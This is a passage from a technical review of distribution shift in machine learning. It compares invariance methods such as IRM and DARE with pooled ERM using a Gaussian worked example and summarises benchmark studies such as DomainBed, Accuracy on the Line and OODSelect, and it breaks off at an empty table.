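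The Gaussian classification model gives the classifier both features by construction, so only the pooled weights, in the ratio 1 to 0.8, are wrong after a reversal. A last layer refitted at m = −1 would use weights of 1 and −1 and reach 92.1% accuracy, but refitting requires labels from the test environment. The experiment shows that a good last layer exists for these features, but not whether training data alone can identify it.

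Their own method, DARE, tries to do so without test labels. If ν_e and S_e are the mean and covariance of the features in environment e, and there are k classes, it solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_e\mathbb E_e\big[\ell(\beta^{\top}S_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}S_e^{-1/2}\nu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf 1\ \text{ for every } e.$$

DARE multiplies the features by S_e^(−1/2), where S_e is their covariance in environment e, so that they have the same covariance in every environment. Its constraint makes the model predict all classes equally at each environment's mean, so a shift in the mean has no effect. At test time, DARE uses an average of the training adjustments. If one scanner produces twice the contrast of another, DARE can rescale the contrast and keep using it, whereas an invariant rule would discard it.

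On Office-Home, a set of pictures in four visual styles, DARE was about three points more accurate than ERM on each unseen style, using the same frozen features. On another benchmark, DARE lowered accuracy in one environment from 66.1% to 62.5%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is optimal in the worst case if new variation at test time is limited outside the directions in which the training means already vary. They also show that its error falls gradually as environments are added, if a few directions account for most of the variation.

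DARE would not prevent the loss in the worked example. With balanced classes, every environment has an overall mean of zero, so the constraint has no effect. Equalising the covariances does not change which direction best separates the classes. With squared loss, the final weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.88, and accuracy after a reversal is 54%, compared with 56% for pooled ERM.

### When dropping a changing feature costs accuracy

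Invariance methods assume that some features determine the label in the same way in every environment. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) study cases where the environment affects the label directly, as when hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis. In these cases, no set of features has exactly the same relation to the label across environments.

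In their simulation, each environment has a Gaussian value e, and

$$c=e+\text{noise},\qquad s=\alpha e+\text{noise},\qquad y=c+\alpha e+\text{noise}.$$

The feature s does not cause y, but it carries information about e, which does cause y. If α and all the variances are 1, the best prediction from both features is (4/3)c + s/3, with a squared error of 1.33. The best prediction from c alone has an error of 1.5, and predicting y = c has an error of 2.

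Slavutsky and Blei model the environment's effect as a random amount added to the prediction in each environment, and average over that amount when predicting in new environments. In the simulation, their method came close to the best possible risk for every α, while ERM, V-REx and especially IRM did worse as α grew. The best rule here is linear in c and s, so pooled least squares would also find it given enough environments from the same population, which means ERM's result is not an inherent limit of pooled training.

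The method also had the highest accuracy on four tasks that involved predicting whether molecules are active in a laboratory test. On two of them, its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition. This could happen if it always predicted the more common answer, so accuracy alone is weak evidence for those two tasks.

A hidden cause can also make a changing feature valuable. In the regression model of Zuo and Wang, Y depends on C₁ and C₂, the learner cannot see C₁, and X is an imperfect substitute for it. For rules fitted to unperturbed data, the expected squared errors are:

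| Test environment | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of standard deviation 4 added to X | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mean of C₁ raised by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |

Dropping X protects against a disturbance of X itself but makes a shift in the hidden cause much more damaging, so neither rule is safer in general.

### Using unlabelled test data to choose a rule

Zuo and Wang therefore propose choosing a new set of features for each test environment. Their method learns from the training environments how summaries of the inputs, such as variances and correlations, predict which set of features will work best. It then computes these summaries from unlabelled test inputs. For example, added noise in X raises its variance, while a shift in the mean of C₁ does not change the variance. The method cannot work when two shifts have the same effect on the inputs but require different features,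 and its gains on a real dataset of incomes were small.

Unlabelled inputs would be enough to detect a reversal in the worked example. With balanced classes, the covariance between z_c and z_e equals m, so it changes sign when the feature reverses. If z_c were specified in advance as the invariant feature, a learner could estimate m from this covariance and set the weight on z_e accordingly. With 1,000 unlabelled examples, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.06 at m = −1, so the learner's accuracy would be close to the in-environment optimum of 92.1%, compared with 84.1% for the invariant-only classifier.

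Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use a similar idea when the rule that generates the labels itself changes. They look for a feature X₂ that the label influences in the same way in every environment. With two classes and a suitable second feature X₁, let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the average of X₂ in each class when X₁ = x. Training data provide these averages, and unlabelled test data provide the overall average of X₂ given X₁. The probability of class 1 in the test environment is then

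$$P(Y=1\mid X_1=x)=\frac{\mathbb E[X_2\mid X_1=x]-g_2(x)}{g_1(x)-g_2(x)}.$$

If X₂ averages 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 2, and its overall average in the test environment is 2.5, class 1 has a probability of 75%.

In simulations with two classes, Goddard and Xiang changed both the distribution of the label's causes and their effect on the label. Their method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for stabilized regression, a method that seeks invariant predictors. It also did best on a three-class task using measurements from a small optical apparatus. The method needs at least one invariant effect of the label when there are two classes. In general, it needs at least one fewer than the number of classes, unless the experimenter assumes a particular form for the probabilities. It also had an advantage over the ordinary network because it used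 unlabelled test data and the network did not.

### When a flat curve is worth its lower starting accuracy

Without any data from the test environment, the choice depends on which environments are likely. Suppose the test value of m is Gaussian with mean M and variance τ². A linear rule with weights in the ratio 1 to ρ then has an average accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+\rho M}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2(1+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

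For positive ρ and M, this falls below the invariant-only accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, when

$$\tau^2>M^2+\frac{2M}{\rho}-1.$$

For the pooled rule, ρ is 0.8. If test environments are centred on the training average, M = 1, the flat curve is better on average only when τ exceeds 1.58, about three times the standard deviation of the training means. At that threshold, about 26% of test environments would be reversals. If the feature is typically weaker at test time, with M = 0.5, the threshold for τ falls to 0.71.

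For worst-case accuracy, the threshold is much lower. The two curves cross at m = 0.35, so the flat curve is better if the classifier has to work in any environment with m below that. This is a strong reason to prefer the flat curve when one bad environment would do serious harm, such as a hospital where most diagnoses are wrong.

The invariant-only classifier is equally accurate in every environment, but its accuracy can still be too low to be useful. If the invariant feature had a mean of 0.3 instead of 1, the classifier's accuracy would be only 62%. A training method may also fail to find this classifier. In the earlier example with two environments and two changing features, the IRM optimum lost exactly as much accuracy as pooled ERM.

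## How do neural networks behave as an image shift is increased step by step?

The formulas so far describe linear rules, and neural networks may respond differently to a growing gap. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li and colleagues shifted images in small steps and measured accuracy at each one. For their main dataset, they added Gaussian noise to every pixel of the MNIST digits, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The noise's standard deviation rises by 0.08 per level, from 0 at level 0 to 0.8 at level 10.

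The researchers trained a small network, with four layers and about 370,000 parameters, on pooled data from levels 0 and 1, so every level from 2 upwards is a new environment. They repeated the training many times with different starting weights and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the ERM networks that did best on clean digits. The last column comes from a Gaussian formula explained below.

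| Level | Standard deviation of noise | ERM network | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4% | 99.4% (fitted) |
| 1 | 0.08 | 98.7% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 97.3% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 82.7% | 82.7% (fitted) |
| 4 | 0.32 | 48.4% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 22.0% | 59% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 12.9% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.56 | 10.0% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.64 | 10.8% | 39% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 9.8% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 10.1% | 32% |

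Accuracy barely changes up to shift level 2, falls 75 percentage points over the next three levels, and then settles at 10%, which is chance for ten digits. A straight line through the results at levels 0 and 2 would predict about 95% accuracy at level 4, twice the actual figure.

Clean accuracy also does little to predict the shift level at which accuracy starts to fall. Across the networks in the table, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points at level 0 and almost 10 points at level 4.

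### What the Gaussian formula explains

With ten classes, the formula needs a small extension. Suppose a linear classifier gives each digit a score, the scores have independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, and the average score of the right digit is d standard deviations above the others. The classifier is right when that digit has the highest score, which happens with probability

$$A(d)=\int \varphi(t-d)\,\Phi(t)^9\,dt,$$

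where φ is the Gaussian density. Pixel noise of standard deviation σ adds variance proportional to σ² to every score, so

$$d(\sigma)=\frac{d_0}{\sqrt{1+c\,\sigma^2}}.$$

Setting d₀ = 4.46 and c = 34 matches the network at levels 0 and 3.

The formula accounts for both ends of the curve. Accuracy starts on a plateau because the right digit's score is so far above the others that a little noise seldom changes their order. It falls to chance but no lower because noise, unlike a reversal, does not favour any particular wrong answer.

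In the middle of the range, the network's accuracy fell more steeply than a linear classifier's should. The noise is twice as strong at level 6 as at level 3, and doubling the noise can at most halve d. A linear classifier with 82.7% accuracy at level 3 should therefore still have about 44% at level 6, but the network had 12.9%.

Part of the reason may be that the noise also changes the average image. Li and colleagues cut off pixel values below 0 and above 1, so noise can only brighten a black pixel. Its average brightness rises to 0.16 at level 5 and 0.28 at level 10. Most of a digit image is black, so the shift combines noise with an offset in brightness. In the two-class worked example, an offset of four standard deviations did slightly more damage than a tenfold increase in the noise's standard deviation. The network's nonlinear layers could also amplify the disturbance, and the accuracy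 figures alone can't separate these explanations.

Li and colleagues suggest another cause. They made heat maps of the image regions that influenced two networks, one trained by ERM and one by CAD, a method that discourages features that reveal the environment. Both networks were highly accurate on clean digits, but the ERM network relied more on small local details, which noise corrupts first, and the CAD network relied more on the overall shape. The maps show only a few images, so they illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

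### Methods change places along the curve

The researchers also trained the network with more than 20 methods designed for new environments, and repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. For each method, they took the three most accurate of 20 networks at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6. The table includes Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores.

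| Method | Small network: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50: level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 57.6% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| V-REx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
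| Spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

With the small network, CAD is one point more accurate than Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points less accurate at level 6. Rankings also reverse among networks chosen using clean digits. DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot identify the environment from them, is less accurate than ERM at level 2 (95.9% against 97.3%) but more accurate at level 4 (57.7% against 48.4%).

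The choice of network matters even more. At level 4, V-REx beats ERM by 12 points with the small network but loses to it by 33 with ResNet-50. With a larger network, ERM's accuracy still fell, but only at stronger noise. One likely reason for the unstable ranking is that the training environments, clean digits and faintly noisy ones, are very similar, so methods that compare environments had few differences to learn from. Adding more training levels reduced the problem but did not remove it.

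Choosing networks at level 4 requires labelled images from that level. The small ERM networks chosen this way were 77.8% accurate at level 4, compared with 48.4% for those chosen on clean digits. The two groups lost 30 and 26 points from level 4 to level 5, so the steep fall is not caused by how the networks were chosen.

### Training on a strong shift

Li and colleagues then asked whether training on strongly shifted images protects a network against milder shifts. They trained networks on clean images pooled with images from one other shift level, using three datasets: the noisy digits, digits rotated by 0° to 80° in steps of 10°, and CIFAR-10 photographs made progressively darker and grainier, as in low light.

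Training on very noisy digits also helped networks classify slightly noisy ones, since a feature that is still readable in heavy noise is usually readable in light noise too. The same did not hold for rotation. Adding strongly rotated digits to the training data could lower accuracy at the smallest angles, compared with training on upright digits alone. A network can probably learn the upright and the rotated digits as separate sets of shapes, neither of which resembles a digit at an angle in between.

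Adding level-5 darkened photographs to the training data protected the network against milder darkening, but adding level-10 ones made it significantly worse at mild levels and even on the original photographs. As in the earlier finding, the networks that did best at one level of darkening could do poorly at a slightly higher one.

An ordering of environments from mild to strong therefore does not guarantee that the strongest one contains what a classifier needs for the rest.

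### Networks trained on large image collections

CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Li and colleagues froze CLIP's features and trained a logistic regression on them to recognise digits. They did the same with networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Training used only clean, upright digits, except where marked in the table. Each level of rotation is 10°.

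| Features and shift | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50, noise | 98.4% | 39.8% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, noise | 98.1% | 55.4% | 35.9% | 21.1% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, noise, level 1 added to training | 97.9% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 41.2% | 18.3% | 11.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, noise | 98.8% | 89.7% | 71.2% | 31.2% | 16.3% | 11.2% |
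| CLIP ResNet-50, rotation | 98.2% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 69.6% | 44.8% | 34.2% |

With CLIP's ResNet-50 features, accuracy fell by 43 points at the faintest noise level, with no initial plateau. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on clean digits lost far less at that step. Li and colleagues suspect that Gaussian noise was rare in CLIP's training images. The rotation results are consistent with this. Tilted objects are common in photographs, and the CLIP features did only slightly worse than training from scratch at small angles and much better at large ones. Accuracy under rotation also stayed well above 10%, perhaps because some digits, such as 0, look much the same when rotated.

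The logistic regression was 21.1% accurate at level 4 when trained only on clean digits, and 76.9% accurate when trained on levels 0 to 4. The features at level 4 therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify the digits. Most of the 77-point loss at that level occurred because the classifier trained on clean digits transferred poorly, rather than because the task was harder.

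Training on slightly shifted images can lower accuracy on heavily shifted ones. With noisy photographs of 15 kinds of bird, adding images at noise level 1 to the CLIP ResNet-50 classifier's training data raised accuracy at level 2 from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered it at level 7 from 19.9% to 15.7%. ImageNet features did better than CLIP features on these birds, but the comparison favours ImageNet features because the photographs came from ImageNet.

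These experiments date from 2023 and used models that were already at least a year old, so current systems may lose accuracy at different levels of shift.

### Does a measured distance predict the loss?

Noise levels put environments in order within one kind of shift. To compare different kinds, an experimenter needs a distance that can be computed for any pair of environments. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, define two such measures, one for diversity shift and one for correlation shift. Let p and q be the training and test distributions of the features that are not invariant. Let S be the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

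$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either environment.

In Colored MNIST, colour's agreement with the label falls from 85% to 10%, so its correlation shift is 0.75, and its diversity shift is zero. In the Gaussian model, reversing the environment-dependent feature from m = 1 to m = −1 gives a correlation shift of 0.683, which equals the total variation distance between the two environments.

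With real images nobody knows p, q or the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to tell which environment an example came from, given the image and its label.
2. Take the features that this network has learned, since these are what differ between the environments.
3. Estimate the density of the features in each environment by placing a small smooth bump on every example and adding the bumps up.
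4. Assign feature values to S where the product of the two densities is close to zero and to T elsewhere, then approximate the integrals by random sampling.

The third and fourth steps require a judgement about what counts as close to zero, and the estimate depends on that cut-off. A Gaussian density is never exactly zero, so by the strict definition even a very large offset produces no diversity shift.

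Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured had mainly one kind of shift. Knowing which kind helps in choosing benchmarks, because a method that works on one may fail on the other. On four datasets dominated by diversity shift, only one of 15 alternative methods had a higher average accuracy than ERM, 71.1% against 70.5%. But the measures can't be used to predict accuracy in a new environment without labels, because the first step in calculating them requires labelled test examples. Correlation shift, like total variation, also rises when a feature becomes more reliable, so a larger value need not mean a larger loss.

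#### Fréchet distance

A distance that needs no labels would be more practical. The Fréchet distance treats the features of each environment as Gaussian, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂:

$$d^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied how test accuracy changes with the distance between training and test images in PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out one style for testing and trained on one, two and then all three of the others, always with the same number of images. Each added style lowered the Fréchet distance between training and test images and raised test accuracy. They conclude that this distance entirely explains the accuracy.

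The experiment cannot support such a strong claim. It has twelve combinations of training and test styles, and every step that reduced the distance also made the training data more varied, so either change could have raised accuracy.

In a harder test, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, fitted a line relating accuracy loss to Fréchet distance for a range of ImageNet-trained networks on artificially corrupted images. They then used the line to predict accuracy on images that differed because of how people had collected them, such as sketches and video frames. Predictions from this and several other distances were unreliable. The two findings are compatible if distance tracks accuracy within one family of shifts but the relation differs between families.

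#### Confidence

Guillory and colleagues had more success with the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Average confidence is usually too high on unfamiliar images, so they used how much it dropped between the original and the new images. In the simplest version, if confidence falls by 10 points, so does the predicted accuracy. Assuming accuracy would not change gave an average error of 23 points on the natural shifts. Using the drop in confidence as the input to the fitted line cut the prediction error by 46% on several difficult datasets, compared with the other methods.

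The Gaussian model shows what each measure can miss. The table uses the pooled rule from the worked example. At the starting point, m = 1, this rule has 92.0% accuracy and an average confidence of about 91%. The Fréchet distance is measured between the inputs, using both features.

| Shift away from m = 1 | Accuracy | Fréchet distance | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature (m = 3) | 99.6% | 1.8 | 99% |
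| Reversal (m = −1) | 56.2% | 1.0 | 82% |
| Offset of both classes (δ = 4) | 56.9% | 4.0 | 94% |
| Noise variance multiplied by 25 | 66.9% | 3.7 | 94% |

The reversal has the smallest distance and the lowest accuracy. Confidence falls by only 9 or 10 points after the reversal, so the simple version of the method would predict an accuracy of about 82%. Under the offset and the added noise, confidence rises while accuracy falls, because both shifts increase the magnitude of the scores and a logistic classifier assigns higher confidence to scores of larger magnitude. Deep networks on natural images evidently behave better than this, but ERM does not ensure that they will.

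A related question is whether anything measured before the shift can identify the network that will lose the least accuracy. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted copies of the images. The more useful signals included how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly and how strongly it responds to small changes in the input. Signals that worked on clean images did not reliably work on corrupted ones, and the best signal varied with the network. The study judged networks by the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. A network that is mediocre on both can have a small gap, so the best signals do not necessarily pick the most accurate network.

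### Severity settings in tabular data

The choice of scale for the horizontal axis also affects tests on data without images. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 200 tables of real data. It leaves the test population unchanged and distorts the training sample, as happens when a hospital recruits whichever patients are easiest to reach. An algorithm selects training rows so that a linear model fitted to them gives a chosen feature too much weight, too little weight, or weight of the wrong sign. Each point therefore comes from a newly trained model, unlike the points on an accuracy curve.

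The benchmark has three settings meant to control severity. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues varied each while averaging over the others, on seven classification and 20 regression datasets. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and regression models by R², the share of variation the model explains.

| Setting | Effect on classification (AUC) | Effect on regression (R²) |
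|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of rows the algorithm may keep | Loss of 0.08 to 0.12 at a share of 10%, shrinking steadily as the share grows | Loss of 0.09 to 0.23 at 10%, also shrinking steadily |
| Importance of the distorted feature | Loss of 0.07 to 0.11 for the most important features, below 0.04 for the least | Loss of 0.18 to 0.29, falling to below 0.07 |
| Size of the change in the feature's weight | No consistent trend when the weight increases | Loss generally grows when the weight increases, but not consistently when it shrinks |

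The size of the change predicts the loss worst, although it looks like the most natural measure of the gap. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that selecting rows to alter one weight also alters the others. In the classification tasks, the weights that the algorithm was not trying to alter changed by a median of about 100% of their original size.

The linear accuracy formula depends only on the ratios of the weights, which may explain why this matters more for classification. The targeted weight can double while AUC hardly changes, if the other weights grow with it. In regression, doubling every weight would change every prediction, so R² would change too.

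## What do these experiments show about real distribution shift?

In the worked example, pooled ERM beats the invariant-only classifier as long as m, the strength of the environment-dependent feature, stays above 0.35, and it falls far behind only when the feature reverses. If real test environments often contained such reversals, training methods designed to learn invariant features should beat ERM on real data, but they did not in a large comparison from 2020.

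### ERM and its rivals on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare ERM with eight alternatives under equal conditions. It contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out environments, with settings chosen using examples set aside from the training environments.

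| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Best of the eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
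| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

The last column favours the alternatives because it uses whichever one did best in each row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no alternative's average exceeded ERM's by more than one point under any of the three. Their ERM networks also beat the best published average on four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning.

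The 52% average accuracy on Colored MNIST makes it hard to see that only one of the three tests involves a harmful reversal. When either of the two usual training environments is held out, the merged training data include the reversed one, so colour is almost useless and ERM relies on digit shape. When the reversed environment is held out, ERM relies on colour and fails. Accuracies of about 73% in each of the first two tests and 10% in the third would produce the 52% average.

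Choosing settings on examples from the test environment raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST to 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ERM. On the five datasets of real pictures, IRM tuned this way was never more than 0.1 points ahead of ERM, and it was 5.6 points behind on DomainNet. Poor choice of settings therefore explains IRM's weak result on Colored MNIST but not on the real pictures.

Zhou and colleagues attribute such differences to the kind of shift. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the misleading signal has few dimensions and changes a lot, which suits methods that compare environments or groups. DomainBed's shifts are mostly subtler and spread over many dimensions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned the datasets, asking why anyone should expect a network trained on realistic photographs to classify cartoons, when in practice it would be easier to collect and label a few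 cartoons.

### Accuracy on the line

A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* examined whether classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules and random forests to deep networks. The models in each comparison were trained on the same distribution and tested on data from both that distribution and another. For many shifts, plotting the probits of the two accuracies against each other gave nearly straight lines, as measured by R².

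| Training data | Out-of-distribution test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
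| Rendered household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |

More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along its line but rarely off it.

Each of these lines compares many classifiers at a single gap between training and test environments, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the gap grows. Accuracy can fall a lot even when the line fits perfectly, because the fit shows only that the loss is predictable from in-distribution accuracy.

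The relation between accuracy in training and test environments did not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours. Its test images come from a hospital absent from training, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation.

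Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel also weakened the linear relationship between classifiers' accuracy on clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on clean images even though one relies on directions in which the images naturally vary little. Equal noise in every direction hurts that classifier more, while noise that mimics natural variation affects both about equally.

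The paper explains the lines with the Gaussian model described earlier, in which the class means shrink, the noise grows and any further movement is in a random direction. Under this model, the probits of the two accuracies have a nearly fixed ratio. If that ratio is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and one with 84% falls to about 76%. The model does not cover reversals.

An upward line can still appear after a reversal, however. Suppose many classifiers weight the two signals in the worked example in the ratio 1 to 0.8, but those with less training data add more irrelevant noise to the score. The extra noise divides both probits by the same factor, so the classifiers lie exactly on a line. The slope of the probit at m = −1 against the probit at m = 1 is (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or 0.11, so classifiers that are more accurate in training are still slightly more accurate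 after a complete reversal.

If the classifiers instead differ in how much weight they give the environment-dependent feature, the line slopes the other way. Increasing the weight from 0 to 1 raises accuracy at m = 1 from 84.1% to 92.1% and lowers accuracy at m = −1 from 84.1% to 50%. The trend therefore depends on both the shift and the choice of classifiers.

### Better in training, worse at a new hospital

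In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a range of models. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They froze everything but the last layer and retrained that layer from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers, 100 from each network.

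Within nearly every group of 100, classifiers with higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one, although the differences at the training hospitals were small. Teney and colleagues then trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushes classifiers to depend on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range, and across them out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

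The worked example produces the same shape without a reversal. As the weight on the environment-dependent feature increases from 0 to 0.5 to 1, accuracy at m = 1 rises from 84.1% to 91.0% to 92.1%, while accuracy in the test environment, at m = 0.5, rises from 84.1% to 86.8% and then falls to 85.6%. Some use of the feature helps in both environments, but the weight that is best at m = 1 is too large at m = 0.5.

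When Teney and colleagues kept only the plain ERM classifiers trained for ten passes and merged all ten groups, the results formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. Large differences between the networks had hidden the smaller trade-off within each one. This matters for benchmarks such as DomainBed, because choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy discards any classifier that trades some of that accuracy for better accuracy elsewhere.

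Teney and colleagues found inverse trends in four of five further datasets. One contains abstracts of scientific papers from different periods, which a language model sorts into 172 categories. Another is Waterbirds, whose makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background, so we can't use it to estimate how often natural shifts do this. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often inverse trends occur.

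They also propose that rising trends occur under mild shifts and falling trends under larger ones, but the size of a shift does not by itself determine the direction of the trend. The environments at m = 3 and m = −1 are equally far from m = 1, yet increasing the weight on the environment-dependent feature, up to 1, raises accuracy at m = 3 and lowers it at m = −1.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

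Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks lack the shift they are supposed to test. They are replying to the many researchers who took the upward lines as evidence that harmful reversals are rare in practice. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. Results on such a benchmark cannot show whether a model ignores environment-dependent features or relies on them.

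The workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) says that a shift exposes a classifier's reliance on non-causal features when the correlation between those features and the label reverses in the test environment, or when the features' signal becomes weak enough relative to their noise. A later paper derives a necessary and sufficient form of this condition. In the worked example, the shift exposes the reliance only when m falls below 0.35. At m = 0.5, pooled ERM still scores 86.3% against 84.1% for the invariant-only classifier, so a benchmark with that test environment would reward the reliance it was meant to detect.

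Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds. They audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real shifts that includes Camelyon17, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to environment-dependent features. For better tests, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some correlations but not others.

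The usual datasets may not reveal some model failures, as a medical example shows. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of X-rays used to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on such images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

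The two sides are partly answering different questions. Salaudeen and colleagues are right that success on a benchmark with no harmful shift is not evidence of robustness to one. But the absence of harmful shifts from most benchmarks could also mean that such shifts are uncommon. The benchmarks would be evidence of this only if we knew that they resembled the environments in which people use classifiers. They are not a random sample of those environments, because researchers assembled them from whatever data were available.

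The audit also relies on the trend to diagnose whether a feature has reversed. An upward line is weak evidence about this if all the models use the feature to the same degree, and the absence of a line does not prove that the feature has reversed. *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that the scatter on Camelyon17 may be partly due to similar images from the same slide or hospital, which reduce the effective size of the test set.

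### Subsets on which better models do worse

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy could also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on a benchmark as a whole, even if the trend is reversed on many of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called OODSelect to look for such examples. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which out-of-distribution examples each one classifies correctly. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.

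Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a_{\text{in}},\,a_{\text{out}}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

Here a_in contains the probits of the models' in-distribution accuracies, and a_out(s) contains the probits of their accuracies on the weighted subset. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

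| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
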